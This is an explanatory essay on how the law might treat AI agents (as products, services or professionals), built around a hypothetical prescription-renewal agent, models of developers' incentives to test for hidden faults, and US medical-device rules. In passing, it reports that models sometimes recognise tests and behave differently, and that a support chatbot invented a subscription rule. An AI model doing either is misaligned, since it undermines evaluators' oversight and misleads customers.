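# Should AI agents be regulated as products, services or professionals?

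## Three ways the law can treat an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text for a person to act on, an agent books the flight, changes the record or sends the order itself. When it gets a step wrong, someone may lose money or come to harm before a person has checked what it did.

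Lawyers mostly fit AI agents into existing legal categories. An agent can count as a product, which must not be defective; as a service, which a contract governs; or as a professional, who needs a licence and answers to a profession. The category sets the duties that come with an agent and the liabilities that follow when it fails. It also helps determine who pays for a fault, and so who has a reason to look for it before release.

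### What counts as an agent

Definitions of an AI agent vary but overlap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes actions on its own in pursuit of complex goals, with only limited human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a test designed to be applied to real products. A system must work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a high-level goal, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions. The Index documents 30 widely used products that met these and some further conditions at the end of 2025. To keep the list manageable, it leaves out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis. Courts cannot leave out these specialised agents, which raise some of the hardest liability questions.

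### Why faults pass the tests

A latent failure mode is a way of failing that is already present in a system but has not yet shown itself, usually because its trigger is rare. Testing before release can miss these failures because test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a fault occurs with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses therefore has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 uses, but will produce about ten failures in a million uses after release.

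Jones and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. They measured how close each test query came to producing a bad answer, even when it produced a good one, and extrapolated from the worst cases. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method works for failures that someone has already thought to measure, and it assumes that the test queries resemble real ones.

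That assumption often fails. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary tests cover too few situations and lean towards deliberately difficult prompts, and that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The team, at OpenAI, instead replayed real conversations and had the unreleased model write the next reply. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. But one misbehaviour predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 occurred at a rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the replayed and live environments. Tools that depend on the state of the outside world are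 especially hard to imitate, and agents rely on such tools.

AI agents fail more often as tasks get longer, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent, an agent completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Longer tasks are also harder to test. If each of ten tool calls can succeed, return an error or time out, there are 59,049 possible patterns, and checking every tool separately covers almost none of them.

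Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents with the same base model or the same tools may fail together, though they add that evidence from deployed systems is thin. If they are right, agreement between two agents that run on the same model is weak evidence that they are correct. The model's maker cannot do all the testing because, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue, it cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once another company has connected the model to a particular set of tools. Someone also has to test the assembled agent, but Staufer and colleagues found published safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 products.

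### An agent that renews prescriptions

A hypothetical agent renews prescriptions for clinics, which pay for it by subscription. One company designed and sells the agent, and another owns the language model it runs on. When a patient asks for a renewal, the agent opens the patient's record, requests the latest lab results, checks them against the limits for the drug and sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

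Sometimes the laboratory-results tool doesn't respond in time. The agent then treats the last result in the record as current, however old it is, when it should stop or hand the request to a clinician.

Nothing in the renewal shows this, and for many patients a fresh result would have led to the same decision. Harm requires both a timeout and a patient whose condition has changed since the last test, perhaps because failing kidneys no longer clear the drug from the blood. The fault will never appear in a test environment where the laboratory always responds. Bengio and colleagues give reliance on outdated information as an example of a problem that may appear only in real use. An outdated value would not look odd to staff either. Clinicians consulted on autonomous prescribing for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) complained that medical records are often already incomplete or out of date.

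### The people around the agent

Four parties matter to the law. The developer is the company that builds the agent or the model it runs on. In the prescription case these are two companies, the agent developer and the model developer. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the clinic. The user is the person who gives the agent tasks or relies on its output, such as a nurse who works through the day's renewals. A third party is a person or organisation that the agent harms and that has no contract with its developer or deployer, such as a driver whom a wrongly medicated patient hits on the road. The patient can also be a third party, because someone whom a public health service treats free of charge usually has no contract with the clinic, whereas someone who pays the clinic does.

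Control over the agent is split among several parties. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a law firm's essay on professional duties, starts from the idea that whoever can control the risk should bear the duties. Developers control the agent's core behaviour, and deployers control its permissions, monitoring and updates. Users can give or withhold consent but rarely see what the system's makers optimised it for, and the driver on the road has no control over it.

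### What each framing asks

Each framing leads a court or regulator to put a different question, and the same fault can look quite different under each.

| Framing | Question | Rules that act before harm | Rules that act after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Was the thing defective? | Approval before sale | Claims for harm from a defect |
| Service | Did the provider keep its contract? | Terms on testing and performance | Claims for breach |
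| Professional | Did the practitioner meet the profession's standard? | Examination and licence | Malpractice claims and discipline |

Under the product framing, the main question would be whether the developer could reasonably have designed a safer agent. In this case it could have, because the agent needed only to check the date of a result and stop when the tool failed. The claimant would first have to persuade the court that software is a product, and courts and statutes differ on that.

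If the law treats the agent as a service, the answer depends on what the agent developer promised in the subscription agreement. The developer broke the agreement if it promised that every renewal would be based on a recent result. If it promised only that the software would be available during working hours, it may have kept the agreement even though patients were harmed.

If the law treats an agent as a practitioner, it compares the agent's conduct with that of a competent human. A competent prescriber who could not get a current laboratory result would ring the laboratory, wait or order a new test, and would not rely on an old result without saying so. At present courts apply that standard to the human professional, not to the software. ZwillGen adds that professionals owe loyalty as well as care, which means they must put the client's interests before their own. A product can be safe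 and work exactly as its maker intended, yet still steer patients towards whatever earns the maker most.

Rules that apply before harm occurs can catch only the faults that an examiner finds. The European Union's AI Act is an example, since it requires checks on "high-risk" systems before they reach the market. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. When rules apply only after harm, a victim has to prove the fault, and a patient who receives a wrong renewal may never learn that a tool timed out.

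How much a victim must prove depends on the type of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes apply the Learned Hand test, named after a judge, under which a defendant was careless if the cost of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < P × L. Strict liability doesn't require proof that care was lacking, but in product law the claimant must still prove a defect. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that courts usually class bad AI outputs as design defects because they come from training rather than a manufacturing error. The inquiry for design defects is much like negligence. Malpractice is a form of negligence in which the profession's standard defines reasonable care. Contract liability depends mainly on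 what the parties promised.

### Several framings at once, and no new legal person

A court does not have to choose just one framing. The patient could sue the clinic for malpractice and the agent developer for a defect, the clinic could claim against the developer under the subscription, and a regulator could already have approved the agent as a medical device. The deployer may still be liable when the supplier is at fault. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* points out that a National Health Service trust, for example, cannot escape its own duty to patients by showing that the defect lay in a third-party developer's tool. Clinicians' overriding worry in *The Clinician's Veto* was that liability for the AI's mistakes would fall on them by default.

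None of this makes the agent a legal person. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that an AI system cannot owe duties or incur liability under English law. Nobody can be liable for software's wrongs in the way an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. A licence for the prescription agent would therefore place duties on the companies and clinics behind it.

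Choosing a framing means choosing which duties apply, and legislators can mix framings. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate, a bill on agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, calls the bill's duties "fiduciary-style", meaning that they resemble a trustee's. It would require agents and "effectively, their providers" to avoid self-dealing, follow the user's instructions, keep records that others can audit, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. O'Keefe and several co-authors, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and impose legal duties directly on agents without necessarily making them legal persons.

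### Who favours which framing

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch makes the fullest case for treating AI agents as products. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he argues that they largely resemble traditional products and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs adjustment rather than replacement. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, so it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, subject to strict liability. He also wants users to answer for risks they knowingly accept, as when a doctor relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. Holding users responsible in this way does not help with latent failures, since a developer cannot warn anyone about a fault it has not found.

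Doctors and health-policy scholars have argued for treating AI agents as professionals. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, and that generative models fit this system poorly because they can do many tasks. They propose licensing clinical AI somewhat as states license clinicians. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary from Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute, adds that one company may build the model, another adapt it and others supply plug-ins, with no clear line of accountability. The prescription agent has the same problem. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery*, however, advises against medical licences for products that practise independently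 and prefers new, voluntary routes within device regulation.

A third camp would rely on contract and other existing law. Its main text is a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. The statement describes existing law, proposes no reform, and concludes that contract, negligence and other established doctrines can generally deal with harm from AI. According to the statement, as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), contract "will generally be the primary basis" for dividing liability within the supply chain. Where no contract applies, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The prescription agent's developer would struggle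 to rely on that exception, because engineers know that network tools time out.

Contract is the weaker part of this position when faults are hidden. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) observes that a model developer may refuse liability for a customer's particular use and require the deployer to take responsibility for testing. If the agent developer passed the same term on to its customers, a clinic that did not build the agent would have to look for the timeout fault, and it probably could not simulate a laboratory that fails to answer. Gardhouse and colleagues point to American experience in which software providers pushed risk management onto end users, and they warn that risk management suffers when those responsible for it lack practical control.

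## When a developer gains from looking for hidden failures

A developer pays for testing before anything goes wrong, but much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed. Its incentive to look for hidden faults therefore depends on how much of their loss it would have to pay for. A small model, with invented figures for the prescription agent's timeout fault, makes this relationship exact.

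### The decision to test

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the agent contains the fault | 0.3 |
| C | Cost of testing | $0.4m |
| d | Probability that testing finds the fault, if it exists | 0.8 |
| F | Cost of repair | $0.5m |
| H | Total harm if nobody repairs the fault | $5m |
| s | Share of that harm the developer expects to pay | varies |

H is based on the assumption that the fault injures one patient in every 20,000 renewals. Over 2 million renewals, that makes 100 injuries, at $50,000 each.

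Testing uncovers a fault with probability pd, the chance that the fault exists and the test catches it. When that happens, society spends F on the repair and avoids H. Society's expected gain from testing is therefore

pd(H − F) − C

which comes to 0.24 × $4.5m − $0.4m, or $0.68m. The test is well worth doing. The developer pays for the same test and the same repair, but avoids only its own share of the harm, so its expected gain is

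pd(sH − F) − C

This second formula applies only if sH exceeds F. If it doesn't, paying for the harm is cheaper for the developer than repairing the fault. The developer would then leave the fault unrepaired even after finding it, so the money spent on the test would be wasted.

A developer that bears all the harm (s = 1) faces the same sum as society. One that bears 20% expects to lose $0.28m by testing, so it doesn't test. Setting the developer's gain to zero gives the share at which testing starts to pay:

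s = (F + C/(pd)) / H

With the figures above, that is about 43%.

A developer's share can easily fall far below that. Suppose half the injured patients learn that the agent was involved, 40% of those sue, half of those who sue win, and the developer pays half of each award, with the clinic paying the rest. Multiplying the four fractions gives a share of 5%.

The 43% threshold assumes that the developer either buys a single test of fixed size or doesn't test. In practice, it also chooses how many renewals to simulate. If the fault appears once in 20,000 renewals, the developer needs about 32,000 realistic simulations, at roughly $12.50 each, for an 80% chance of seeing it. If it can buy any number at that price, it does best to buy about 34,000 when it bears all the harm. When it bears half the harm, it does best to buy about 17,500, which leaves a 42% chance of missing the fault. When it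 bears less than about 27%, it does best to buy none.

The developer also has to rely on its own estimate of p, and liability does not correct an estimate that is too low. If the developer puts the chance of a fault at 10% when the true figure is 30%, the threshold rises to 110%, and the developer won't buy the $0.4m test even if it must pay for every injury.

### When ignorance pays

At a share of 5%, an undiscovered fault costs the developer $0.25m. If testing reveals the fault and the law treats the developer no differently for knowing about it, the developer leaves it unfixed and still pays $0.25m.

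A company that knew of a danger and kept selling is usually more likely to lose a negligence case, and an American jury may add punitive damages. This extra liability is the knowledge penalty, K. A developer that has found a fault pays either F to repair it or sH + K for doing nothing, whichever is less. If K is greater than $0.25m, repair is cheaper, so the developer spends $0.5m on a fault that would have cost it $0.25m had it never looked. It is $0.25m worse off even if the test was free. Since the test finds a fault only 24% of the time, the expected loss from accepting a free test is $0.06m, and a developer that cares only about money will refuse the test.

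Once somebody has found the fault, the penalty works as lawmakers intend, because the developer spends $0.5m on repairs that prevent $5m of harm. But the penalty also discourages the developer from looking for the fault in the first place.

| Developer's share of harm | What it does if it learns of the fault | Buys the $0.4m test? | Accepts a free test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Repairs only if the knowledge penalty forces it to | No | Not if the penalty applies |
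| 10% to 43% | Repairs without being forced | No | Yes |
| Above 43% | Repairs without being forced | Yes | Yes |

The 10% line is F/H, where the developer's share of the harm equals the cost of repair. Between 10% and 43%, cheaper testing would help more than harsher penalties. Below 10%, lifting the knowledge penalty removes the developer's reason to avoid looking for failures without giving it a reason to look.

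### Faults in agents already in use

The analysis so far assumes that a developer that repairs a fault escapes the penalty, but the repair may prompt people the agent has already injured to sue. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) models this problem for drugs and other goods. A manufacturer learns privately that its product may be dangerous and has to decide whether to recall it and whether to pay for more research. Without a recall, only a fraction π of liability claims would succeed, since victims cannot easily tell what hurt them. A recall looks like an admission that the product is dangerous, and the model assumes that everyone who has suffered that kind of harm then sues and wins.

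Let α be past sales divided by the sales still to come. If the product is harmful and the manufacturer keeps selling it, the manufacturer faces liability in proportion to π(1 + α). If it recalls the product, it faces liability in proportion to α. The difference, π(1 + α) − α, is the weight it gives to the harm a recall would prevent. Suppose π is 80%. When past and future sales are equal, the weight is 60%. When past sales are four times future sales, the weight is zero, and the manufacturer won't recall the product however sure it is of the danger. It won't pay for research either, because it wouldn't act on the findings.

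Ben-Shahar's example of such a flood of claims is Baycol, a cholesterol drug that Bayer recalled in 2001. He reports that nobody had sued before the recall and close to 15,000 people sued within a year of it. The model probably overstates the effect, because real victims still have to prove their cases after a recall. But it isolates the cause, which is that victims can't always trace their injuries. If they could, π would be 1, a recall would bring no extra claims, and strict liability would lead the manufacturer to do the right amount of research.

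Before a first release there are no past sales, so α is zero and the distortion disappears, which is one argument for testing early. Agents complicate this because developers update them often. A test of the next version can reveal a fault that the current version shares, so even a test before release may expose the developer to claims from existing patients. Unlike a drug company, an agent developer can replace its product remotely without saying why, which protects future patients but leaves those already harmed unaware of the fault.

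Some courts go further and judge a design by what people learned after its sale. Under this rule, a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the danger at the time. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) uses asbestos litigation as its leading example. In a 1982 asbestos case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, a New Jersey court suggested that the rule would encourage companies to invest in safety research.

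In the model, the court is right if hindsight liability makes a developer pay more for staying ignorant, because the developer then pays for faults it never found. Ben-Shahar (2005) disputes the court's reasoning for cases where victims cannot see what caused their injuries. A developer's incentive to test depends on the difference between what it pays if it stays ignorant and what it pays if it finds out. Hindsight liability increases that incentive only if victims would discover the cause without the developer's help, and a patient injured by an outdated laboratory result probably would not.

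### Duties to disclose test results

A duty to publish bad results can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested, so silence hurts the firm less than an admission would. When disclosure is compulsory, a firm that finds a bad result has to publish it. Testing is then worth less to firms, and fewer of them test.

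Either rule can turn out better, because compulsory disclosure lets buyers learn more from each test but leads firms to run fewer tests. A firm that must publish a risk still gains something from knowing it, because it can set its price accordingly. A disclosure duty alone therefore weakens the incentive to test but doesn't make ignorance profitable, whereas the knowledge penalty in the prescription example does.

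In their model, the choice between the two rules makes no difference under strict liability, because buyers know the firm will compensate them in full and so don't need to know the risk. Under negligence, firms take the care the law requires and pay no damages, so buyers bear the remaining harm and the problem returns.

In this model, the buyers are also the people who get hurt, and they use the information only to decide whether to buy. The prescription agent is different because the clinic buys it but the patient gets hurt. Information can also do more good in the agent's case than in the model, because the developer can use it to repair the fault.

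### Strict liability and negligence

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), the standard comparison of these two kinds of liability, uses taxis as an illustration. Both rules make drivers careful, but some accidents happen anyway. Under negligence, a driver who took due care pays nothing for those accidents, so fares don't include their cost and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, the driver pays for them too, so fares rise and demand falls.

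Some of the agent's renewals will go wrong however good the software is. If the developer pays for these failures, the subscription price will include their cost, and clinics will send the agent only the renewals that are worth that price. If careful developers pay nothing, the price will leave out that cost and clinics will send the agent too many renewals.

Shavell's 1992 article, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, extended the theory from taking care to finding out about risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his finding that strict liability leads people to acquire the socially best amount of information. In the model here, perfect strict liability means s = 1, where the developer's gain from testing equals society's. Negligence does not guarantee the socially best amount,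 and the result depends on exactly what the court asks.

A court might ask whether the developer should have tested. Under the Learned Hand test, it would compare the $0.4m cost of testing with the $1.08m that testing was expected to save, and find the developer careless. A developer that expected this ruling would test. But a court might ask only whether the developer acted reasonably on what it knew, in which case not knowing about the failure would be a good defence.

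A negligence rule can also encourage too much investigation. Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed in another 1992 article that someone who learns enough to meet the legal standard escapes liability even for harm that still occurs. Information can therefore be worth more to that person than to society. This problem seems minor for latent faults, because it arises only when the standard is precise enough for developers to know when they have done enough.

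*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) sets out three typical assumptions of the basic theory: buyers can observe how careful a firm is, courts can verify it, and the firm learns nothing privately between the sale and the harm. Hidden faults in software make all three less realistic. A judge can see that the developer had a testing programme, published a safety report and put a warning on the screen, but would find it much harder to see whether anyone simulated a laboratory that fails to answer, or how many realistic renewals the developer ran.

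Suppose a light test costs $0.05m, finds the fault 5% of the time and satisfies any court. A developer that buys it will pay nothing if patients are later injured, so it would gain nothing from the deeper test. Society gains less than $0.02m from the light test and gives up the $0.68m that the deeper one would have produced. A court could reduce this loss by demanding the test logs and hearing experts on what the testing left out, although the logs would include only the tests that somebody thought to run.

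Strict liability avoids that inquiry if the claimant doesn't have to prove a defect. Traditional American doctrine generally reserves such a strict rule for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, so few agents would qualify. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. A successful agent would soon fail that requirement, even though its harm grows with its use.

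Insurance can weaken the incentive to learn under either rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle modelled injurers who dislike risk and don't know whether their activity is safe or dangerous. Finding out lets them choose better precautions, but they risk learning that those precautions and their insurance will cost more than they hoped. If they buy insurance before finding out, they can protect themselves against that risk, so they may be better off not knowing. Insurers reduce this problem when they raise premiums after claims, but with a fault this rare, the first claim may come years after release.

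### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) treats limited assets as one reason why injurers choose to be negligent. If the prescription agent's developer has $1m, it can pay at most 20% of $5m of harm, even if it is liable for all of it. That is well below the 43% threshold, so the developer doesn't test.

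In dollars, the threshold is F + C/(pd), or about $2.17m. The developer tests only if it expects an undiscovered fault to cost it at least that much. This sum does not depend on H. If clinics use the agent for ten times as many renewals, the harm rises to $50m, and a developer that can pay needs to bear only 4.3% of it for testing to be worthwhile. The developer with $1m still has only $1m to lose, so it will not test however large the harm becomes.

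Scale therefore strengthens only large companies' incentive to look for hidden failures. This is a problem for agents because a small company can build one on a large company's model and sell it to thousands of clinics. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets would make more money available to victims, but would improve testing only if the insurer checked the developer's work or priced the policy according to it.

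### Regulation as a substitute

When liability fails, the state can simply require the test. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a journal the following year, identifies four considerations for choosing between the two:

- whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether victims might never sue
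- how much each system costs to run

The prescription agent's developer knows the software far better than any official does, which favours liability. But patients may never learn why they fell ill, and a small developer could not compensate them all, which favours regulation. It is harder to judge which would cost more to run. A regulator has to examine every agent, including the 70% that don't contain this fault, whereas courts deal only with harm that leads to a claim.

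A regulator who wanted to require the right test would need to know p, d, H and the costs, and would often get them wrong. In Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), neither regulation nor liability controls risk properly on its own, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. He argues for using them together. A rule can force every developer, however poor, to run the tests that the regulator knows about, while liability gives developers with money a reason to look further.

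Rules that require product testing can leave some risks untested. Polinsky and Shavell noted that American regulations required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the cables would last. Similarly, a rule for AI agents that renew prescriptions might require testing their accuracy when every tool works, but not when one times out.

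### Whether reputation already does the job

Customers can punish a developer without going to court. If clinics cancel their subscriptions after a failure, the developer loses money whatever its legal share of the harm, and it may test thoroughly for that reason alone. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues more generally that market forces and regulation already push many manufacturers towards safety, while litigation is expensive. As Hylton (2013) notes, it concludes that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied by defending the consumer's right to obtain redress from manufacturers. A model of testing leaves out compensation, which is also a purpose of liability.

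How well reputation works depends on what customers know. Shavell's 1980 article illustrates this with restaurants. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to give them food poisoning, careless restaurants lose business and liability is unnecessary. But if diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a restaurant can't charge more for cleaning its kitchen, so none of them cleans. Clinics choosing among agents may also know only the average risk, especially if the agents run on the same few models and their developers publish little about safety.

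Some AI companies have reacted to public failures. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how a customer-service chatbot at Cursor, a coding company, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many programmers cancelled, and the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. In 2021 Amazon quickly updated its Alexa assistant after it suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger. In both cases the failure was obvious, people knew which company was responsible, and the news spread. Both companies acted after release, so the cases are better evidence that concern for reputation leads companies to repair faults than that it leads them to find faults before release.

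The prescription fault has none of those features. The renewal looks normal, and the patient who falls ill is not the one who chose the software. Suppose the developer would lose $10m of subscriptions if clinics traced injuries to its agent. With a legal share of 5%, it already expects to pay $0.25m for an undiscovered fault, so it needs another $1.92m at stake before it will buy the test. The threat of losing subscriptions is enough if clinics have at least a 19% chance of tracing the injuries. A large hospital group that audits renewals against laboratory records might well have that chance, but a small clinic probably would not.

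Even then, the developer must expect clinics to give it more credit for finding the fault than blame for having it. If clinics would cancel after hearing that a test had revealed a dangerous fault, reputation adds to the knowledge penalty and gives the developer another reason not to run the test.

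## Medical-device rules: evidence before sale and control of later changes

Medical-device law bars developers from selling a device until they have produced evidence that it is safe. This gives even a company with too few assets to fear a lawsuit a reason to test. But the company tests to get permission to sell, which it can get without finding every fault.

Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software with a medical purpose that regulators treat as a separate device rather than as part of a machine. The prescription agent decides whether a patient's treatment continues, so it would very probably qualify as SaMD in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices.

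### The intended-use statement and the risk category

The developer of a medical device writes a few sentences stating its intended use, meaning its purpose and the conditions for using it, and this statement determines what the regulator reviews. AdvaMed's *AI White Paper* (2025), from the device industry's trade body, gives the example of a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system's intended use is to analyse retinal images of adults diagnosed with diabetes and give a screening decision without a clinician. The developer therefore needs evidence only about that disease, those patients and that kind of image.

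The prescription agent's developer might declare that the agent renews 20 listed drugs for adults, using a laboratory result no more than 90 days old. An agent that ignored the result's date would then breach the developer's statement, so somebody would have to test whether it checks the date. If the developer declared only that the agent "renews prescriptions for adults with long-term conditions", the statement would not draw attention to the date.

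In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a scheme that sorts software used as a medical device into four categories, with IV the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how heavily decisions about care rely on the software's output.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical decisions | Output informs clinical decisions |
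|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

An agent that sends prescription renewals by itself belongs in the left-hand column. It would fall into category III or IV if it renewed a blood thinner, and category II if it renewed a mild skin cream. Software with several uses takes the highest category that applies to any of them, so a developer can lower the category by leaving out the dangerous drugs.

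The categories guide regulators but do not bind the FDA, which sorts devices into its own three legal classes. The FDA also withdrew the guidance on the clinical evaluation of SaMD that it had adopted from the Forum, on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

### Hazard analysis and design controls

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A developer that follows it lists the hazards, traces the events by which each could hurt someone, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer then reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard gives priority to safer design, then to protective measures such as alarms, and then to warnings. Many companies also use failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each component could fail and what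 would follow.

This step has the best chance of catching the prescription agent's fault. The laboratory-results tool is a component, and one obvious way it can fail is by returning no result. If it times out in one renewal in 200, and one in 100 of the affected patients is harmed, that gives the one injury in 20,000 renewals assumed earlier. The standard's ranking also leads to the right repair, which is to make the agent stop when it has no fresh result. A note asking clinics to check dates would be the last resort.

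IEC 62304, a companion standard for medical software, requires developers to assess how dangerous their software is by assuming it will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the odds of a bug. Liability doesn't correct a developer's over-optimistic estimate, but this standard stops the developer from using that estimate to give its software a lower safety class.

Naming a failure also makes it much cheaper to find. The developer needed about 32,000 realistic renewals to have an 80% chance of happening on an injury. Once an engineer has listed "laboratory does not answer" as a possible failure, one test with a forced timeout and an old result in the record will expose the fault. If this cuts testing costs from $0.4m to $0.05m, the share of harm at which testing pays for itself falls from 43% to about 14%.

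Hazard analysis works less well on the language model inside the agent than on a tool, which can fail in a few ways that engineers can list. The model might misread a unit, confuse two patients' notes or treat a clinician's joke as an instruction, and engineers would not think of all these errors by going through a list of components.

Design controls turn the hazards into requirements and tests. They are the records a device company must keep to show that it built what it planned.

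| Step | What the developer does | The timeout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Design input | Writes down what the device must do | Caught if the list includes "never renew on a result older than 90 days" |
| Design output | Produces the code and specifications | Caught if a reviewer compares the code with that requirement |
| Verification | Tests the device against the inputs | Missed if no input mentions dates or failed tools |
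| Validation | Tests whether the device meets users' needs | Missed if the test laboratory always answers |
| Change control | Reviews and retests each change | Missed if the fault was there from the start |

Every later step depends on the inputs, which are the hardest part to write for generative AI. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticises the FDA for discussing how to test generative devices, whose outputs vary from one run to the next, without explaining how a developer should write the requirements that a test would check. In her view, the agency should arguably have addressed that question first.

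### Three routes to the American market

The amount of evidence the FDA asks for depends on the route a device takes.

| Route | Which devices | What the developer must show | Usual clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices with an earlier equivalent | "Substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale | Often none, or tests on stored data |
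| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | That general rules, plus special ones written for the new type, make it reasonably safe and effective | Often a clinical study |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from the device's own evidence | Usually clinical trials |

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. The developer names an earlier device, called a predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the developer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The reasoning is that repeating the clinical work would teach regulators little if the new device does the same job as an acceptable earlier one in much the same way.

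A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences add up and the reasoning weakens as the chain grows. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains in *FDA-cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks* and found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied descended from a predicate without AI.

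The maker of the first agent to renew prescriptions on its own would probably find no suitable predicate and would have to use the De Novo pathway. A rival maker could then cite that agent as the predicate for its own. Both agents would have the same intended use and might even run on the same language model, yet one might stop after a timeout while the other carried on, and a comparison of intended use and technology would not reveal this difference.

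The FDA can close the gap with the special rules it writes during De Novo review, which bind every later device of the same type. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician, after a study of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The rules it wrote for IDx-DR require clinical performance data from later systems of that type, even when they seek clearance through 510(k). For renewal agents, the FDA could require each developer to show what happens when every tool fails. Competitors would then have to test for what one company discovered, which a damages award against one company does not require.

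### How much clinical testing AI devices get

Published evidence on FDA-authorised AI devices is limited. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on existing data. For 93, they reported no evaluation at more than one site. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 226, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Both studies relied on public documents, so they may have missed unpublished evidence that companies gave the FDA.

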